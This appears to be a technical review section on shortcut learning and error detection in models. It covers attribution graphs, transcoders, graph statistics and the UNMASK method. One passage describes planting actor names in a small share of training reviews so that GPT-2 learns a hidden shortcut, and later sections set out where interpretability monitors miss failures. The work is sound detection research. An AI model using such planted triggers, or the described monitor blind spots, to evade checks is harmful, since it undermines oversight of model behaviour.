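Two common assumptions about distribution shift can give different accuracy estimates from the same unlabelled data. Suppose half of the reference patients are sick, and a test is positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. A classifier that predicts disease whenever the test is positive is right 80% of the time. In the new data, 84% of tests are positive. If the chance of disease given each test result is unchanged, the new accuracy is 77%. If instead the test is still positive for the same shares of sick and healthy patients, then 90% of the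 new patients must be sick and the accuracy is 88%. Without labels, the data can't show which assumption is right.

The same difficulty can hide a shortcut. Suppose every sick patient in the reference data has both a lesion and a tag, and every healthy patient has neither. One model uses only the lesion, and another uses only the tag. At a new hospital, technicians tag half of all films at random.

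| Lesion | Tag | Share of reference data | Share of new data | Lesion model | Tag model | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50% | 25% | Sick | Sick | Sick |
| No | No | 50% | 25% | Healthy | Healthy | Healthy |
| Yes | No | 0% | 25% | Sick | Healthy | Sick |
| No | Yes | 0% | 25% | Healthy | Sick | Healthy |

The lesion model is still right every time, and the tag model's accuracy has dropped from 100% to 50%. Yet each model calls half of the patients sick, as before, and we can suppose that both do so with the same confidence as before. Each model also puts all its attribution on its own feature, with the same spread of scores as in the reference data. Mougan Navarro's test therefore gives an AUROC of 0.5 for both models, and the confidence threshold gives both an estimated accuracy of 100%. (The proof for linear models doesn't apply to the tag model, because it requires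 some reliance on the core feature.)

A test on the inputs could detect that lesions and tags no longer occur together, but it would give the same result for both models. The reference data also don't show which cue a model should rely on. If the disease followed the tag instead of the lesion, the unlabelled data would be the same but the two models' accuracies would be reversed.

Monitoring inputs, predictions or attributions can't detect a shift that changes outcomes but leaves the inputs the same. Suppose a network predicts which patients will die within a month, and it relies on a tag that marks films from intensive care. If a new treatment then saves most intensive care patients, the tag stops predicting death, but the films look the same. Predictions and attributions depend only on the network and the films, so their distributions don't change either.

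In the two-model example, comparing the models' answers would at least reveal a problem, because they disagree on half of the new patients and one of them must be wrong each time. If we know that the disease follows either the lesion or the tag, the true diagnosis of one patient they disagree on is enough to show which model has failed.

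## Evidence from large language models

Most of the models in the earlier sections give one answer per input, so each input has one attribution map. A large language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token has its own map covering the prompt and the answer so far. A 500-token answer therefore has 500 maps, and the analyst has to choose which to summarise.

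In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed failures on four benchmarks, including a set of tasks for AI agents where the input averaged more than 12,000 tokens. They left out the marker that opens every input, because it often receives a disproportionate share of the attribution. This choice affects statistics such as entropy. If the marker gets half of the attribution and 50 words share the rest equally, entropy is 2.65 with the marker and 3.91 without it.

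A language model's shortcut may also be a way of reasoning rather than a part of the input. The model might copy from whichever passage shares the most words with the question, or multiply whenever a question contains two numbers. No single token is the shortcut here, so an attribution map over the input may look ordinary. This is one reason to study the model's internals as well.

### How an attribution graph is built

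An attribution graph shows how features inside a model contribute to one another and to an output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that most later studies adapt.

It starts with the feed-forward blocks of a transformer, whose individual units often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers train a substitute called a transcoder, which imitates a block's output using a large set of features, few of them active at any one time. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. The graph for one prompt then takes five steps:

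1. Replace the blocks with transcoder features, and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
2. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation at the values they have on this prompt, so that contributions between features simply add up.
3. Make a node for each input token, active feature, error term and likely output token.
4. Connect source $s$ to target $t$ with an edge of weight $A_{s\to t}=a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection.
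5. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

For example, a "multiply" feature might receive 3.0 from a multiplication sign, 0.5 from one earlier feature and −1.0 from another. Its total input is 2.5, and it becomes active if this exceeds its threshold.

The last step typically removes nine out of ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too many to read for every output, so researchers compute statistics from it.

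### Depth, density and centralisation

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, use six statistics of a graph's shape. Depth is the number of edges in the longest directed path. For a graph with $|V|$ nodes and $|E|$ edges, density and average degree are

$$\mathrm{density}=\frac{|E|}{|V|(|V|-1)},\qquad \mathrm{average\ degree}=\frac{2|E|}{|V|}$$

The measure of centralisation is the largest PageRank, which is roughly the share of time that a random walker following the edges would spend at its most visited node. The other two statistics count patterns among groups of three nodes, such as three nodes with no edges between them.

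Two small graphs show how these numbers differ. In the first, a token connects to the output through a chain of three features. In the second, four tokens connect directly to the output.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Density | Depth | Largest PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 4 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.30 |
| Four tokens to one output | 5 | 4 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.52 |

(PageRank here uses the usual damping factor of 0.85.)

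Density also depends on the size of the graph. If the average degree stays the same, doubling the number of nodes roughly halves the density, so density is hard to compare between short and long texts.

None of these statistics depends on what the features mean. A graph that runs through a feature for an actor's name can have the same shape as one that runs through a feature for praise. Maps A and B had the same problem, but here a person inspecting the graph can read the feature labels.

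### Errors in single reasoning steps

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of graph statistics. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct work through Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and school-level word problems step by step. They then built a graph at the last token of each step.

The statistics fall into three families. The first summarises the whole graph, including the number of active features and the model's confidence in the next token. The second describes the nodes, including how strongly features are active and in which layers. The third describes the graph's shape, including density, centrality and path lengths. A classifier combines them all to predict whether the step is wrong.

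The classifier needs labelled steps. For the two synthetic tasks, the team kept a step only when a larger language model and a computer program agreed on its label. For the word problems, they used the larger model's labels alone. They discarded every step after the first mistake in a solution, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation with a wrong number counts as correct.

The table gives AUROC for detecting wrong steps. The probes are classifiers fitted to the model's internal activations instead of its graph.

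| Score | Boolean | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best confidence score | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Best probe, fitted on the same task | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Graph classifier, fitted on the same task | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Graph classifier, fitted on Boolean | – | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Graph classifier, fitted on arithmetic | 0.62 | – | 0.57 |
| Graph classifier, fitted on word problems | 0.46 | 0.55 | – |
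| Graph classifier, fitted on all three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Graphs clearly contain information about errors that confidence scores miss. It is harder to judge how much better the graph classifier is, because it used labelled errors and the confidence scores did not. The probes also used labels, but they may have been weak baselines, since on two of the three tasks the best linear probe used the word embeddings, before any layer had processed the text. The Boolean result is also imprecise, because only about 50 steps in that test set were wrong.

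The shape of the graph contributed least. On arithmetic, removing the shape statistics lowered AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the node statistics lowered it to 0.883. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from which features are active and how strongly, which simple measures of shape leave out.

Some of the signal may also reflect how hard a step is. When the team built the graph before the model had written the step, AUROC was still 0.86 on arithmetic and 0.70 on word problems. A graph built at that point can't show a mistake in a calculation the model has yet to perform. The number of operators in an expression doesn't explain the result either, because the classifier kept its advantage among expressions of equal length.

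Poor transfer between tasks is the main obstacle to a label-free warning. A classifier fitted on Boolean steps did worse than guessing on word problems, and vice versa. Fitting on all three tasks restored most of the performance, but this requires labelled errors from every task.

Looking for unusual graphs wouldn't solve this either. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the statistics in two dimensions, the wrong steps formed a dense group inside the range of the correct ones, while some correct steps lay in a region of their own. The outliers in that plot would therefore be mostly correct steps.

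The graphs were more useful for finding the cause of an error. Given $7\times((5+9)+7)$, the model multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The classifier flagged the step, and the team traced the problem to a strongly active multiplication feature in the last layer. With that feature set to zero, the model added first and reached the correct answer, 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a multiplication feature. These two cases show that particular features can cause errors, but they are not evidence that a graph's density or depth causes them.

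### Wrong answers from retrieved documents

Guo and colleagues studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers questions using documents that a search system supplies. They ran Llama 3 8B Instruct on three benchmarks whose questions require facts from several passages. Another language model judged the answers, and the team selected 500 correct and 500 wrong ones from each benchmark.

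On all three benchmarks, the graphs of wrong answers had shorter paths and fewer connections than those of correct answers, and their attribution depended more on a single hub. The same pattern appeared in a second model, Qwen3 8B.

The balanced sets don't control for answer length, and a longer chain of reasoning allows longer paths. But length alone wouldn't easily explain why correct answers have denser graphs, since density tends to fall as graphs grow. Comparing answers of similar length would show whether length explains the differences.

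Guo and colleagues then mixed relevant and irrelevant passages for 667 questions. In wrong answers, less attribution flowed among the words of the question, and more flowed from the question to parts of the answer that matched the documents. They interpret this as the model choosing text that superficially resembles the question. That behaviour is similar to the question-answering shortcuts that Štefánik and colleagues measured.

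An intervention supports this interpretation. It strengthened attention among the question's words, weakened early attention to the documents and kept the question influential in later layers, which raised accuracy from 56.5% to 61.6%. This suggests that the way information moves through the model causes some of its errors, though most errors remained.

Guo and colleagues also trained a neural network on labelled graphs to detect wrong answers. On average, it was 11.5% more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was correct. However, the self-check counted an answer as correct whenever "yes" was more likely than "no". A model that almost always gives "yes" the higher probability would score about 50% on a balanced set, even if that probability were noticeably higher for correct answers. Using the same labels to choose the self-check's threshold would make the comparison fairer.

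In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) found much smaller differences in a model that answers questions about images. They compared 50 correct answers with 100 hallucinated ones, using labels from GPT-5. The entropy of the feature activations averaged 3.75 for correct answers and 3.71 for hallucinations, equivalent to about 42 and 41 equally active features. Average path depth was 3.14 for correct answers and 3.13 for hallucinations.

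A classifier fitted to five graph statistics had an AUROC of 0.68. Random guessing scored 0.55 in the same table, which gives an idea of how noisy a test with 150 answers is. The direction agrees with Guo and colleagues, in that wrong answers were slightly more concentrated, but the difference in depth did not reappear. (The two teams define depth differently.)

*Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) also links errors to the structure of a graph, but its graph consists of attention weights instead of attributions. It reports that bottlenecks in this graph accompany hallucinations, and it uses a linear probe to separate hallucinations from factual answers.

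### Failures on ordinary benchmarks

Tan and colleagues looked for a recognisable form shared by 57 failures of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on tests of instruction following, programming and mathematics, but found no cleanly separable groups.

They explained the difference between two raw output scores,

$$\Delta\ell=\ell(\text{wrong token})-\ell(\text{right token})$$

where the right token is one that would have put the answer back on course. They could find such a token for only 17% to 41% of the original failures, depending on the benchmark. Because the method needs the right token, it can diagnose a known failure but can't warn of an unknown one.

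Maps over the input were enough to explain 34 of the 57 failures. The team built graphs for the other 23 and clustered them by how attribution accumulated from layer to layer, which produced groups of 13, 7 and 3. When they clustered the same failures by where the attribution came from, the new groups agreed with the old ones no better than chance.

This doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues, who compared wrong answers with correct ones, because failures can differ widely among themselves and still differ on average from successes. Tan and colleagues had no correct answers for comparison, and 23 graphs are too few to reveal rare types of failure. But the result makes it less likely that one simple rule will catch most failures.

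Among the explained failures, the most common problem was too little attribution to a token that mattered. In one example, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the model wrote a comma because it gave too little weight to the word "commas". A person who knows which word should have mattered can spot this in the attribution map, but entropy and the Gini index can't reveal it.

Before refining their criteria, two annotators agreed in only 47% to 71% of cases on whether an attribution map explained a failure. After discussion, their agreement on the programming failures rose to 88%.

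Tan and colleagues also found that attribution shifted towards the right token in larger models and later in training. They take this as evidence that the models improved in the intended way rather than by using spurious cues. But their scores explain $\Delta\ell$, so the scores should shift this way whenever a model comes to prefer the right token, whatever the reason. The increased weight on the user's instructions is better evidence, because it identifies a cue the model should use.

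### Right answers reached by a shortcut

The labels in these graph studies record whether an answer or step is right, not how the model reached it. For example, a model that evaluated "A and B" and "A or B" by repeating the value of B would be right for six of the eight possible combinations. It would get "False or True" right but "True or False" wrong.

A checker would label those six steps correct, although the model used the same shortcut in all eight. If the eight graphs looked the same, a classifier fitted to the labels would have an AUROC of 0.5, even though the shortcut caused every error.

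Conversely, many errors don't involve a shortcut. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, the model got a digit wrong when calculating $1.0175^{20}$, which may just mean it is bad at arithmetic. To test a warning about shortcuts, researchers need to know which answers, correct or not, depended on one.

### Planted actor names in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) created such a test by inserting actors' names into film reviews. In the training data, one name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify the reviews. The table shows its accuracy when the names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews.

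| Test review | Name from positive reviews | Original name | Name from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A shortcut in very few training examples can have a large effect. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the misleading name caused the model to misclassify almost every review.

To find out how the model used the names, the team replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a review containing a neutral name. The effect came mainly from a few attention heads in the last layers. These heads gave extra attention to the planted name and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review.

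This led to Head-based Token Attribution. The method first selects the set $\mathcal H$ of attention heads whose output strongly favours one label over the other. It then scores token $i$ by

$$\mathrm{HTA}_i=\sum_{h\in\mathcal H}\alpha_{h,i}\,d_{h,i}$$

where $\alpha_{h,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to the token, and $d_{h,i}$ is how far the information it would copy from there favours one label. For example, a head that pays 0.6 of its attention to a name whose information favours "negative" by 4 gives that name a score of 2.4 towards "negative".

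Eshuijs and colleagues compared the scores of planted names with those of random names in the same reviews. Their method and LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of the input, both separated the names better than Integrated Gradients did. Their method left a wider gap between the two groups, so its threshold is easier to set. It also needs only one run of the model, whereas LIME needs at least a thousand.

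With the selected heads switched off, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points instead of 30, while accuracy on the original reviews barely changed. This is good evidence that the heads caused most of the shortcut's effect.

The test still depended on knowing to look at names. On reviews without planted names, the method highlighted "4/10" and part of the director's name "Tarantino", both plausible natural shortcuts. But it also highlighted "good", which a sentiment classifier should use.

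Its maps were more concentrated than the others, with an average entropy of 3.47 compared with 4.51 for LIME and 5.26 for Integrated Gradients. These averages come from reviews without planted names, so they compare the attribution methods but don't show whether a shortcut changes entropy. Anyone with the trained models could check this by measuring entropy for the same review with a planted name and with a neutral one. The same comparison could test depth, density and centralisation, including on reviews that the model classifies correctly.

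The method may also work less well for shortcuts that involve several words. A language model can gather information about a whole sentence at its full stop, so a high score there might reflect the entire sentence.

### Proposing cues and removing them from the text

UNMASK, a method from August 2026, looks for shortcuts without using attribution maps. It starts by having a language model suggest them, so that no person has to suspect the right cue beforehand. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe how it then tests each suggestion:

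1. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each as a short piece of code that can check any text for the pattern.
2. Task labels show which patterns occur unusually often with one label. The association has to hold in two separate parts of the data.
3. The trained classifier makes predictions for examples where the pattern is present but the true label is a different one. The pattern stays on the list if the classifier still favours the associated label more than it does without the pattern.
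4. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. The classifier relies on the pattern if its probability for the associated label falls by a clear margin.

For example, if removing "never" from a sentence pair lowers a classifier's predicted probability of contradiction from 0.80 to 0.62 without changing how the sentences relate, the classifier was relying on the word itself.

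Ravuru and Srivastava tested two small classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using edits, they confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten patterns associated with a label, and RoBERTa on six. Neither classifier relied on one pattern, even though the odds of its label were ten times as high when it was present.

UNMASK also passed a test on sentiment classification. It found words strongly associated with positive or negative reviews and had enough examples to test 13 of these patterns, none of which counted as a shortcut. When an edit replaces "wonderful" with other praise, the review stays positive and so does the prediction. UNMASK can tell such core features from shortcuts because the model that makes the edits has to interpret the text.

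That judgement acts as a trusted reference, but it can be wrong. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava also note that an edit can change other properties of the text, and that they usually removed several patterns together, so the measured effect may overstate each pattern's importance.

Retraining BERT's last layer with groups built from the patterns also raised worst-group accuracy on a dataset of online comments from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work with hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%.

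UNMASK needs task labels but no failure labels, so it comes closer to a label-free warning than the graph classifiers do. However, it can find only patterns that a short piece of code can detect, which rules out most styles of reasoning. An optional filter also discards patterns that cover too much of a class, on the assumption that they define the class, so it could remove a shortcut that appears in nearly every example. If a shortcut occurs with only one label, the third step has no examples to test.

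### Practical limits for large models

Graph statistics require access to a model's weights, so outside users can't compute them for models available only through a company's servers. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a public library that builds attribution graphs for open models. *circuit-tracer* is also described as a library for building these graphs, and it needs a model that already has trained transcoders.

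Training transcoders takes a lot of compute. Zhao and colleagues used a corpus of 10 billion tokens and 32 high-end graphics processors for a model with 8 billion parameters. Computing each graph takes still more, and they describe their method as too computationally intensive for practical verification. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the method can extend to larger systems. But none of the four studies that computed graph statistics on failures used a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

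The graph's accuracy also depends on how well the substitute model matches the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but without high confidence. The substitute's top prediction matched the original's in 50% of cases. Error terms correct the mismatch on any one prompt, but they don't explain the part of the computation that they replace. Zhao and colleagues include the influence of these error terms among their statistics, so a classifier could be responding to the errors themselves.

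Because the graph holds attention fixed, it shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to that token. This can hide part of a shortcut. In the film reviews, planted names worked partly by attracting extra attention. A graph would show the information that the heads copied from a name, but not how the name attracted that attention.

At the threshold that catches 95% of wrong steps, Zhao and colleagues' classifier also flags 37% of correct arithmetic steps and 80% of correct steps in word problems. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, so about 3% of the arithmetic alarms would be correct. Long outputs make false alarms more likely. Even if the classifier flagged only 1% of correct steps, 63% of faultless 100-step answers would contain at least one false alarm, assuming the alarms were independent.
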